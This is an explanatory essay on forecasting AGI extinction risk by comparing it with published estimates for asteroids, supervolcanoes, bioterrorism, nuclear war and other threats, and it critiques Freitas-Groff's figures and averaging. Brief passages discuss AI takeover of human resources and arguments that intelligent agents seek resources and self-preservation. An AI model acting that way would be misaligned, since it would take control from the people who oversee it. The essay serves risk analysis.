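# Other Causes of Human Extinction as a Reference Class for AGI Risk

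## What a reference class is, and why one is sought for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers think that AGI could cause human extinction, especially once it is far more capable than humans. Others think this is very unlikely. Neither side can estimate the probability by counting past cases, as an insurer does for car crashes, because humans have never gone extinct and we know of no civilisation that has built AGI.

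A forecaster can still count other events that resemble this one. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Zach Freitas-Groff, 2023) gathers several candidate sets of events. One is other alleged causes of human extinction, such as asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, whose probability someone has estimated on some empirical basis. The proposal is to start from those estimates and adjust for whatever makes AGI different. This applies a general forecasting method, which is easier to see on a smaller problem.

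### Reference classes, base rates and odds

Suppose a builder promises to finish a kitchen extension in ten weeks. The owner learns of twenty similar extensions in the same town, fifteen of which finished late. Those twenty jobs are a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to the one in question that the frequency of an outcome among them helps estimate its probability in that case. The frequency, here 75%, is the base rate. If the owner knows nothing else about the job, 75% is also a sensible prior for its finishing late. A prior is the probability someone holds before considering evidence specific to the case.

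Evidence specific to the case then updates the prior, and the arithmetic is simplest in odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance of overrunning is odds of three to one. Suppose the owner finds that all the materials are already on site, and that this is true of 60% of jobs that finish on time and 20% of jobs that overrun. The evidence is a third as probable if the job will overrun as if it won't. Multiplying the prior odds by this one third, called the likelihood ratio, changes them from three to one to one to one, or a 50% chance of overrunning.

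The final estimate depends as much on the starting point as on the evidence. An owner who had simply trusted the builder, and started from a 10% chance of overrunning, would end up below 4% after seeing the same materials. The choice of class matters too, because counting only this builder's jobs, or only extensions to old houses, would probably have given a different base rate each time. Choosing a class for AGI is much harder, and there are several rival classes.

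### The case for starting from a base rate

The builder in this example forecasts from the details of the job, which psychologists call the inside view. The owner treats the job as one of many, an approach they call the outside view. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers strongly tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. This makes their forecasts too optimistic, because they anchor on their own plans and scenarios.

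The best-known example comes from Daniel Kahneman's *Beware the ‘inside view’*, which describes a team he worked with in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. He had known this when he gave his own estimate, which was still in line with everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later.

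Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast in this case a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. He claims only that, in general, if the reference class is "properly chosen", the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies, and that this figure should be "the anchor for further adjustments." The American Planning Association encourages planners to use the method alongside traditional ones on non-routine projects, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

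Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting tournaments for decades, and the journalist Dan Gardner give similar advice in *Superforecasting*. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Outside First* (2015), they imagine someone guessing whether a particular family, the Renzettis, owns a pet. The best forecasters would first look up the share of American households with pets, about 62%, and only then adjust that number using what they know about the Renzettis.

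The tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 provide better evidence than these stories. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen et al., 2016) reports on four of them, each lasting roughly nine months. Researchers randomly assigned volunteers either to a control group or to a training module of less than an hour, which covered base rates and several other principles. The trained forecasters were more accurate in all four years, by about 6 to 11%. In the last year they also ticked boxes to record which of ten principles they had used for each forecast, and the use of comparison classes (another name for reference classes) was the only one significantly linked to better accuracy.

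People don't report their own reasoning very reliably, so Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, built a text classifier that detects comparison classes in what forecasters wrote. One example is a question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's craving for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. Across 69,263 forecasts from the earlier tournaments, the correlation between using comparison classes and accuracy was 0.32, the highest for any feature of the writing they measured. In a 2019 tournament with different participants, it was 0.18.

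These effects are moderate, and their cause is not entirely clear. The randomised experiment tested the whole training package, and the finding about comparison classes is a correlation. Forecasters who look up base rates may well be more careful in other ways too. Karvetski and colleagues also say that the outside view carries no guarantee, since a shrewd insight into an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude class of dissimilar cases.

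A bigger problem for AGI is that researchers tested these methods on a different kind of question. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that the tournament questions generally concerned geopolitical events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Extinction by AGI may be decades off, its probability may be far below 10%, and if it happened, nobody would survive to score the forecast. Kokotajlo concludes that the research does not directly show whether reference classes help with long-range questions about AI. He thinks, though, that the habits that helped forecasters in the tournament look like general truth-finding skills, and he recommends using the outside view much more than comes naturally.

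*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, on matters where change is rare. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. This suggests that forecasting skill doesn't always disappear after a year or two, but the finding concerns expertise and doesn't isolate the effect of using base rates. Good generalist forecasters have a less encouraging record on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament on existential risk and finds that participants underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters, people with proven records on other questions, underestimated it the most.

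So the evidence supports the habit of finding a base rate before thinking about the details, but it doesn't establish a particular number for AGI risk or how far to adjust from the base rate.

### Which outcome, and over what period

It helps to define the event before looking for a reference class, because writers on AI risk often conflate three outcomes. Human extinction is the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Extinction is one example, and another is a future in which people survive but can never again run their own affairs. Takeover means that AI gains control of resources or decisions that humans would otherwise hold. Freitas-Groff measures it as the share of resources otherwise available to humans that AI ultimately controls.

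Each of these can happen without some of the others. A pandemic that killed 90% of people would leave hundreds of millions alive, so it would not be extinction, and it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never recovered. If AI systems ran most of the economy while people lived well, that would be a takeover on Freitas-Groff's measure, but he notes that it could in theory increase human potential.

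Freitas-Groff uses the known threats to estimate only the chance of extinction, not the chance of takeover. A low estimate from this class is therefore compatible with a high chance that humans lose control of a great deal. The boundary of the class is also a bit blurred, because one of his sources counts a collapse of civilisation without recovery together with the death of everyone.

Comparisons of risk can also mislead when the figures cover different lengths of time. The annual risk from a threat is the chance that it causes extinction in a year in which the threat is possible. The per-event risk is the chance of extinction given that the threatening event happens. A large asteroid impact might be very dangerous, but the annual risk is far lower than the per-event risk because almost every year passes without an impact. Comparing the annual risk from asteroids with the risk from AGI over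 the whole future would make AGI look more dangerous partly because the AGI figure covers a longer period.

It isn't obvious whether AGI risk should be measured per event or per year. If most of the danger comes soon after the first superhuman system appears, its arrival is like an impact, and the per-event risk is the natural comparison. If the danger continues for as long as such systems exist, an annual risk fits better, and it accumulates over the decades. Freitas-Groff gives both kinds of figures, along with totals for the first ten and fifty years, and says that choosing between them is a judgment call. He also admits that it is hard to say what counts as one "event". All of these figures assume that superhuman AGI is built, so they don't account for the chance of that happening by a particular date.

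### The argument from other extinction threats

Freitas-Groff entered his document in a 2023 essay contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which wanted arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft (2023) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it won one of two second prizes, worth $37,500, from a field of 135, and that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and non-academic, and he asks readers not to treat his priors as definitive.

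His general case for reference classes draws on the research above. He quotes Kahneman and Lovallo's judgment that, when people apply the inside and outside views with equal skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate." He adds that people are bad at judging probabilities close to zero, and that a set of comparable events can at least put their estimates in the right range. He also argues that reference classes can test a theory. Many arguments about AGI say that almost any intelligent agent will seek resources and try to preserve itself, whatever its final goals. If so, intelligent animals should behave this way too, and we can check whether they have.

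None of this singles out asteroids and pandemics as the right comparison. Freitas-Groff gives two reasons for choosing them, and he thinks either would be enough to make the class informative.

One proposed reference class for AGI is the set of things that people argue could cause human extinction. Its proponent thinks a compelling argument is basically all anyone has for the claim that superhuman AGI threatens extinction, and there are compelling arguments about supervolcanoes and asteroids as well. He would bet that many educated readers, given a book's chapters on those hazards without the social context or any further historical evidence, would rate them about as threatening as AGI. Researchers have since estimated the danger from some such threats, and those estimates roughly indicate how much weight to give an alarming argument before anyone has been able to check it. The weakness is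 that the class contains only threats that somebody could estimate, and these may differ systematically from the rest.

His other reason is about the outcome, and would hold even if the arguments about AGI were nothing like the arguments about asteroids. Extinction from any cause requires a very specific set of things to happen together, since almost every human has to die at around the same time. If that is hard to bring about, it should be hard for every cause, including AGI. Estimating the probability of extinction from AGI to the right order of magnitude would then mostly mean doing so for human extinction in general. This seems the stronger reason, because it rests on people being numerous, widely scattered and hard to kill off completely, and doesn't depend on how persuasive anyone finds the arguments about other risks. It does assume that extinction is about equally hard to bring about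 whatever the cause.

Freitas-Groff raises three objections to his own comparison. First, AGI may be an agent, and something that pursues goals is more likely than an accident to kill everyone, so the estimates for other threats may be too low for AGI. Second, the danger from AGI is more speculative than the threats in the class, whose capacity to cause extinction has been fairly thoroughly vetted, so the same estimates may be too high. Third, an observation selection effect may make long-standing natural risks a poor guide to recent, man-made ones, because observers will tend to find themselves in a world where those natural risks are low. On balance, he expects the class to give too low a figure, mainly because AGI may be an agent.

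## How the chance of extinction is estimated for each known threat

Because there are no past human extinctions to count, researchers have mostly used four indirect methods. They infer an upper limit on the risk from how long humans have survived, multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that it would kill everyone, extrapolate from small disasters to enormous ones, or collect other people's published estimates. Fossils and craters provide fairly good data on natural threats, but there is much less evidence on man-made threats, which resemble AGI more closely.

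### The survival record

Humans have survived every natural hazard of the last 200,000 years, which would be surprising if natural extinction were at all likely in a given century. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to estimate the highest plausible rate of extinction from natural risks alone, meaning those our ancestors also faced. The length of time our ancestors survived is evidence about all natural risks together, including any that a list of hazards would leave out because scientists haven't discovered them yet.

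If the chance of extinction is the same small number, μ, every year, then the chance of surviving one year is 1 − μ, and the chance of surviving t years is (1 − μ)^t, which is almost exactly e^(−μt). A constant rate is a simplification, but it fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. If the rate varied, the same calculation still puts a limit on its average.

We already know that humans survived, and what we want is μ. So the researchers ask how probable 200,000 years of survival would be at each possible rate. At one extinction per 100 million years, survival for that long is 99.8% likely. At one per 10,000 years, its probability is about 1 in 500 million. To find an upper bound, they pick a rate at which our survival would be a tenth as probable as it is at the very low rate:

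e^(−μ × 200,000) = 0.1

Taking natural logarithms gives μ × 200,000 = 2.303, so μ is 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000 a year. Replacing 0.1 with one in a million raises the logarithm to 13.8 and gives a much more cautious bound of about 1 in 14,000 a year. Dating humanity's origin to more than 200,000 years ago would lower both bounds.

| Starting point | Years survived | Annual bound at relative likelihood 0.1 | Annual bound at one in a million |
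| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The 0.1 is a likelihood ratio, like the one for the builder's materials, not a 10% chance that the true rate is above the bound. Someone who initially thought that rates of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 100 million were equally plausible should now favour the lower rate by ten to one. The true rate could be far below the bound.

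Freitas-Groff takes a best guess from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, who also co-wrote the survival paper. The midpoints of Ord's ranges are 1 in 400,000 a year based on the age of our species, 1 in a million based on the split from the Neanderthals, and about 1 in 6.7 million based on the age of the genus. The highest is nearly seventeen times the lowest, and the estimates differ only in which group counts as "us". The figure for the genus is the most debatable, because the calculation counts all of the genus's two million years as survival even though several species of *Homo* died out in that time and only our own lineage survived.

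Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check their bound against other species. The typical extinction rates they cite for mammals go up to 1.8 per million species-years, or about one extinction per species every 560,000 years, and other estimates are considerably lower. The median hominin species (humans and our extinct relatives) lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Mass extinctions are much rarer, with 18 in the last 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

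All of these rates are well below 1 in 87,000 a year, but one extinction every 560,000 years exceeds the tightest bound for the genus, which is one every 870,000 years. So the comparison supports a natural risk of around one in a million a year, give or take a factor of several, but can't establish much more than that. Humans may also be safer than a typical mammal because we are numerous and widespread and eat almost anything, although our large bodies and long generations slightly raise our risk. The researchers also modelled whether the calculation is biased because only survivors can do it, and concluded that any bias is probably small.

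The bound's main limitation is that it covers only risks that have not grown. Modern life could make some natural hazards worse, for instance if air travel spread a disease that would once have stayed local, or if a country mistook a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Even so, the bound implies that if natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the danger by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the genus bound is right.

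Humanity's 200,000 years of survival can't be used to estimate the chance of extinction from entirely new risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on all natural risks combined. The one in a thousand figure is an assumption, but the example shows that a man-made threat could easily exceed the natural rate.

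### How often it happens, and whether it would kill everyone

For a single hazard, the usual approach is to split the annual risk in two:

annual risk of extinction = chance of the event in a year × chance that the event kills everyone

Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often these threats occur. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected the following intervals from the literature. A flood basalt is a vast outpouring of lava, and a gamma-ray burst is an intense flash of radiation from an explosion in deep space.

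| Event | Average interval |
| --- | --- |
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 or 1.1 million years, depending on the study |
| Flood basalt | 32 million years |
| Supernova (exploding star) | 100 million years |
| Gamma-ray burst | 170 million years |

The lethality of these events is mostly guesswork, since nobody has seen how people fare after one. Researchers tend to choose a severity above which they treat an event as an extinction threat. In the figures that Freitas-Groff takes from Ord, the cutoff for asteroids is 10 km, about the size of the one that struck when the dinosaurs died out. For supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, it is the loss of more than 30% of the ozone layer. This method sets the chance of extinction at 100% above the cutoff and zero below it. Some researchers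 think that groups of people would survive even a 10 km asteroid, in which case the true risk is lower than the frequency of such impacts.

For asteroids, tracking is a better guide to the near future than the long-run frequency of impacts. Astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and Ord's figure for this century is a hundred times lower than his figure for an average century. No comparable search is possible for volcanoes.

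Freitas-Groff also seems to have made a mistake when using these figures in the AGI comparison. He lists the chance of an asteroid over 10 km as about 1 in 1.5 million per year in an average century. That would make such asteroids four times as frequent as those of at least 5 km in the table above, which is impossible because every asteroid over 10 km is also over 5 km. Most likely, 1 in 1.5 million is Ord's chance per century, and Freitas-Groff entered it as a chance per year. His figures for supernovae (1 in 5 million) and gamma-ray bursts (1 in 2.5 million) are also far too high to fit the intervals in the table, probably for the same reason. If so, the correct annual figures are a hundred times smaller.

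The risk from volcanoes is disputed. A 2004 study estimated that eruptions of over 1,000 cubic kilometres happen more than a million years apart, while a 2018 study estimated only 17,000 years. If the later study is right, our species has survived about a dozen of them. Had each carried a 20% chance of killing everyone, our chance of surviving twelve would have been about 7%, so a lethality that high is hard to believe. Had each carried a 5% chance, our odds would have been better than even, so our survival doesn't rule that out. At 1 in 17,000 a year, these eruptions are slightly less frequent than Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' most cautious upper bound on the yearly chance of extinction, 1 in 14,000, although their paper describes the frequency as exceeding it. The frequency is about five times their less cautious bound of 1 in 87,000, so that bound can hold only if most such eruptions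 leave survivors.

The best test is Toba, a volcano in what is now Indonesia, whose eruption about 74,000 years ago was the most severe of the past two million years. Some researchers have argued that it nearly drove humans extinct, citing signs that the population shrank drastically at about that time. Most of the later evidence suggests otherwise. Some African climate records show no severe volcanic winter, and people living in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after the eruption. Most great ape species also show no population crash, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that a short, severe disaster followed by a quick recovery could be missing from these records, some of which average over decades.

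Freitas-Groff left Ord's supervolcano figures out of his list because he couldn't see how to convert the frequency of eruptions into a risk of extinction. That's reasonable, but the asteroid and supernova figures he kept have the same problem, although Ord's cutoffs make it harder to notice.

Even the frequencies are less reliable than they look when an event is rare and the record is short. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of how researchers quantify existential risks, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) give the example of an asteroid with a 0.4% chance of striking each year. There is about a 67% chance that a hundred years of records would contain no strike, and in that case an analyst who counted only strikes would underestimate the risk. They suggest counting near misses as well, as some researchers have done for nuclear war.

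### Extrapolating from small attacks to enormous ones

Biological attacks have never killed anything like the whole population, so there is no frequency of extreme cases to start from. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extrapolate from smaller ones by assuming that deaths follow a power law. Under a power law, making an event ten times bigger always makes it rarer by the same factor, whether the deaths go from 10 to 100 or from 100 million to a billion. In its simplest form,

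chance that an attack kills at least x people = x^(−α)

The exponent α sets how quickly attacks become rarer as the number of deaths increases. Earlier research on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons estimated it at about 0.5. At that value, the frequency of attacks is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths, so an attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times rarer.

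The square root of 5 billion is about 70,700, so one attack in 70,700 should kill at least 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that there is one attack a year, in line with the historical rate, and that 10% of attacks on that scale would eventually lead to extinction, for example because society broke down. That gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

Freitas-Groff extends the curve to 8 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive, and drops the 10% because he considers it an intuitive adjustment. The square root of 8 billion is about 89,400, so the risk is 1 in 89,400 per attack, or 11 in a million a year. This is eight times the original estimate and the highest annual figure in his list of specific threats.

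Freitas-Groff does the same for biological attacks in wartime, using an exponent of 0.41 that earlier researchers had fitted to the death tolls of wars in general. This gives each attack about a 1 in 11,500 chance of killing at least 8 billion people. He counts six such attacks in the past two hundred years, so the chance of that many deaths is 2.6 in a million per year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases of use or possible use between 1915 and 2000, and estimate a 10% chance of an attack per year after allowing for how many of the cases happened in the World Wars. Using their rate would more than triple Freitas-Groff's estimate.

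These numbers are less precise than they look, partly because they are so sensitive to the exponent α. At 8 billion deaths, a change of 0.1 in α changes the answer about tenfold, so α = 0.4 gives about 1 in 9,100 per attack and α = 0.6 gives about 1 in 870,000. A modest error in fitting α to small attacks, which hardly matters for predicting other small attacks, therefore greatly changes the estimated chance of extinction.

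The estimate also makes the doubtful assumption that somebody dies in an attack every year, because it combines one attack a year with a formula that gives a 100% chance of at least one death per attack. In a 2015 review that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents killed anyone, and 24 biological crimes led to one death in total. Many of the events they count are hoaxes or threats. Counting only fatal attacks would cut the estimate by more than a factor of ten.

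There is also no reason to expect the same curve to continue to extinction. A power law has no upper limit, so this one implies that almost a third of the attacks that kill at least 8 billion people would kill at least 80 billion, ten times as many as exist. The real curve has to bend somewhere, and it may well do so before 8 billion, because the last survivors would tend to be the most isolated and the hardest to reach. The 10% was a crude allowance for the gap between a vast death toll and extinction, and Freitas-Groff removed it without replacing it.

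An error in the exponent could push his figure either way, but the shortage of fatal attacks and the likely bend in the curve both suggest that it is too high. The main reason it could be too low is that it is based on past attacks, which used older technology. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their model conservative because it doesn't allow for biological weapons becoming easier to make.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also tried two other approaches. The first uses an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, or around 200 in a million a year. The second multiplies the chance that research on dangerous pathogens leads to a global pandemic, by accident or misuse, by an assumed 1 in 10,000 chance that such a pandemic causes existential catastrophe. That gives between 0.016 and 0.8 in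 a million a year. The highest of these estimates is more than ten thousand times the lowest, and they say even this range could be off by many orders of magnitude.

Beard and colleagues rate extrapolation and simple models of this kind as low for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness. They point to two estimates of the risk of a pandemic from influenza research that differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, although both used the same simple model. They still see one use for such figures, as priors for later analysis, and Freitas-Groff wants to use them this way. But a prior matters most when there is little evidence to correct it, as is the case with AGI.

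### Collecting published estimates

Most of the remaining man-made threats in the class come from one report, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, which Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) wrote for the Global Challenges Foundation. They set out to assemble the best available estimates for twelve dangers. They searched the academic literature, compared the results with the priorities of organisations working on global risks, and held workshops with risk experts and people from finance. They kept only dangers that people could do something about, so nearby gamma-ray bursts are not on the list.

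The report gives two probabilities for most risks. The lower one is for an "infinite impact", which the executive summary defines as either the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering from which it never recovers. The higher one is for reaching the "infinite threshold", a disaster large enough that it could start a chain of events leading to an infinite impact. The final column below divides the lower probability by the higher to give the implied chance that a disaster at the threshold goes on to become an infinite impact. The figures cover 100 years, except those for climate change, which cover 200.

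| Threat | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact | Implied chance of going from one to the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% | 1 in 500 |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 1 in 77 |
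| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 1 in 67 |

Pamlin and Armstrong explain the low figure for pandemics by saying that a disease leaves infrastructure and ecosystems intact, so survivors could recover more easily. It's less clear why a supervolcano at the threshold would be 15 times as likely as a nuclear war to lead to an infinite impact, and each ratio may reflect two estimates from different sources. Pamlin and Armstrong report that most experts assume an AI capable of crossing the threshold would probably be capable of the worst outcome too, so they give AI 0–10% for both levels.

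Freitas-Groff divides each infinite-impact figure by the number of years it covers and uses the result as an annual chance of extinction. This gives 1 in 2 million each for nuclear war and climate change, 1 in a million each for synthetic biology and nanotechnology, and 1 in 77 million for asteroids. The asteroid figure is within a factor of two of Ord's average if Ord's number is read as a chance per century, which is further evidence that Freitas-Groff misread Ord's number.

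These figures should be too high as estimates of extinction, because an infinite impact includes a permanent collapse that leaves people alive. Pamlin and Armstrong don't separate the two outcomes, so we can't tell how much too high the figures are. For a threat like nuclear war, collapses with survivors could make up most of the total. Pamlin and Armstrong write that none of their risks is likely to cause an infinite impact directly, and that some couldn't physically do so.

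The estimates also vary widely in quality. Pamlin and Armstrong describe them as ranging from rigorous calculations for asteroids to "guesstimates by interested experts" for AI. They found very few estimates for pandemics that could kill two billion people or more, and they doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of an infinite impact from nuclear war before a war begins, because the outcome depends heavily on the season and the weather. In the executive summary, they call all of their figures "placeholder estimates" to be refined later. Beard and colleagues criticize the report for not using a transparent method to reach its probabilities, and suggest that any update use a structured procedure in which experts explain and revise their answers.

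Freitas-Groff was unsure whether to include these figures, but did so because the sources behind each one he used seemed to him to have a serious empirical basis. That is easy to accept for asteroids but much harder for nanotechnology, where the report mentions only some expert estimates with significant uncertainty. He left out the category for unknown dangers because its only source was a survey of experts. Pamlin and Armstrong put the chance of an infinite impact from unknown dangers at 0.1% over a century, more than three times the total for the seven threats in the table. Leaving it out is consistent with his rule, but it removes the largest number in the report apart from the one for AI.

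More recent research hasn't produced firm estimates to replace the earlier ones. For nuclear war, researchers mostly disagree about how much smoke from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere and block sunlight. One team of climate modellers estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from famine, while another group's model of a regional war produced much less soot and milder effects. Even under the worse estimate, around 3 billion people would survive. Nuclear war looks unlikely to cause extinction on its own, though it would leave the survivors much less able to cope with other disasters.

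Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. Other researchers reply that hardly anyone has studied the worst cases, and that warming could make other disasters more likely or more deadly. Any method that treats each threat separately would leave out this indirect risk.

Natural pandemics also look very unlikely to kill everyone. Disease contributed to only about 4% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, often alongside other causes. Estimates for engineered pandemics differ widely. Ord's personal estimate is a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe this century. Averaged over the century, that is more than 300 times Pamlin and Armstrong's annual figure for synthetic biology. Freitas-Groff excludes Ord's estimate because it is subjective. His figures for engineered pandemics therefore come entirely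 from the power law and from Pamlin and Armstrong, which also involve a good deal of judgment.

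## How the known threats are turned into one starting figure for AGI

Freitas-Groff gets his starting figure by averaging the estimates for the known threats. His main list has sixteen entries, each an annual chance of extinction. In the table below, the first two adapt the power-law estimates of Millett and Snyder-Beattie, the next seven come from Ord's *The Precipice*, and the last seven come from Pamlin and Armstrong's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. All sixteen add up to 18.1 in a million a year.

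| Entry | Annual chance, in a million | Share of the sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bioterrorism | 11.2 | 62% |
| Biological attack in wartime | 2.61 | 14% |
| Asteroid over 10 km, average century | 0.667 | 4% |
| Asteroid over 10 km, this century | 0.00667 | under 0.1% |
| Supernova, average century | 0.2 | 1% |
| Supernova, this century | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| Gamma-ray burst | 0.4 | 2% |
| Star disrupting the planets' orbits | 0.000000005 | almost nothing |
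| Collapse of the vacuum of space | effectively 0 | almost nothing |
| Climate change | 0.5 | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.5 | 3% |
| Global pandemic | 0.01 | under 0.1% |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.013 | under 0.1% |
| Supervolcano | 0.003 | under 0.1% |
| Synthetic biology | 1 | 6% |
| Nanotechnology | 1 | 6% |

### Two ways of averaging

Freitas-Groff gives less weight to entries that largely repeat each other, and his weighted mean is 1.08 in a million a year. Equal weights give 1.13, so the weighting hardly matters. Over fifty years, the risk is

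1 − (1 − 0.00000108)^50 ≈ 50 × 0.00000108 = 0.0054%

or about 1 in 18,500. This is the chance that superhuman AGI would cause extinction within fifty years of being built, if it were an average member of the class. It isn't his forecast. In the comments on his post, Freitas-Groff says that his final beliefs are higher than his priors.

He also reports a geometric mean of 0.000365% over fifty years, or about 1 in 274,000. A geometric mean averages orders of magnitude, so the geometric mean of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 is 1 in 1,000, while the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 198. The two methods give very different answers when the entries differ as much as these do, and here the arithmetic mean is fifteen times the geometric mean.

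The arithmetic mean seems a better choice than the geometric mean. Suppose a new threat is equally likely to resemble one with a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone or one with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Its overall chance of killing everyone is then half the first chance plus half the second, which is their arithmetic mean. Forecasters often use geometric means to combine several people's estimates of the same quantity, and Freitas-Groff cites work on that problem. But his figures for gamma-ray bursts and nuclear war are estimates of different quantities.

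The geometric mean also depends heavily on threats with near-zero probabilities. The figure for a collapse of the vacuum, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached, is an upper bound of 10^−660 a year. If left unchanged, that entry alone would pull the equally weighted geometric mean below 1 in 10^48. Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest value on the list, which with equal weights gives a geometric mean of about 0.02 in a million. Deleting the vacuum collapse and the wandering star instead would give about 0.17 in a million, nearly nine times as much, but would raise the arithmetic mean by only 14%.

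### How much depends on each entry

The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because the largest entries dominate it. Bioterrorism alone accounts for 62% of the sum, and the mean of the other fifteen entries is 0.46 in a million. The mean of all sixteen therefore mostly reflects the bioterrorism estimate, which is sensitive to the power-law exponent. Changing the exponent from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the mean to 7.3 in a million, and changing it to 0.6 would lower the mean to 0.5 in a million.

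The mean for the class also depends on Freitas-Groff's adjustments to the two biological estimates. Using Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own figures instead lowers it by about two-thirds, to 0.39 in a million. Their figure for bioterrorism is 1.4 in a million. For biological warfare, they start from one new war every two years and a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a war would kill more than 5 billion people. They assume that biological weapons would cause 10% of such disasters and that 10% of those would end in extinction, which gives 0.5 in a million a year.

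Some threats also appear more than once. There are three entries for asteroids and two for supernovae. The entry for synthetic biology overlaps with those for biological attacks, since an attacker might use an engineered pathogen. One way to tidy the list is to add the four biological entries together and average the repeated entries for asteroids and supernovae. This leaves ten threats, with a mean of 1.76 in a million.

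The suspected mix-up between centuries and years in the natural entries is real, at least for asteroids. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry 2021) gives the same two figures from *The Precipice* as chances per century, 1 in 1.5 million for an average century and 1 in 150 million for this one. Freitas-Groff's asteroid entries are therefore a hundred times too high, and the entries for supernovae and gamma-ray bursts probably are too.

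Dividing all five natural-hazard entries by a hundred lowers the equally weighted arithmetic mean by only about 7%, because those entries contributed little to it. The equally weighted geometric mean falls by about three quarters, which is another reason not to rely on it.

The next table shows how each change alone would affect the arithmetic mean. All figures use equal weights. The last two rows add estimates that Freitas-Groff left out.

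| Change to the list | Mean annual chance, in a million | Over fifty years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.13 | 0.0057% |
| Correct the five natural entries | 1.05 | 0.0053% |
| Remove bioterrorism | 0.46 | 0.0023% |
| Restore the original biological figures | 0.39 | 0.0019% |
| Combine overlapping entries into ten threats | 1.76 | 0.0088% |
| Add Pamlin and Armstrong's unknown dangers | 1.65 | 0.0083% |
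| Add Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics | 20.7 | 0.10% |

Each of these figures is an average for a single threat. The chance that any of the known threats, such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, causes extinction is closer to the sum of the entries. Ignoring overlaps, that sum is 18.1 in a million a year, or about 0.09% over fifty years, which is about seventeen times the 0.0054% figure.

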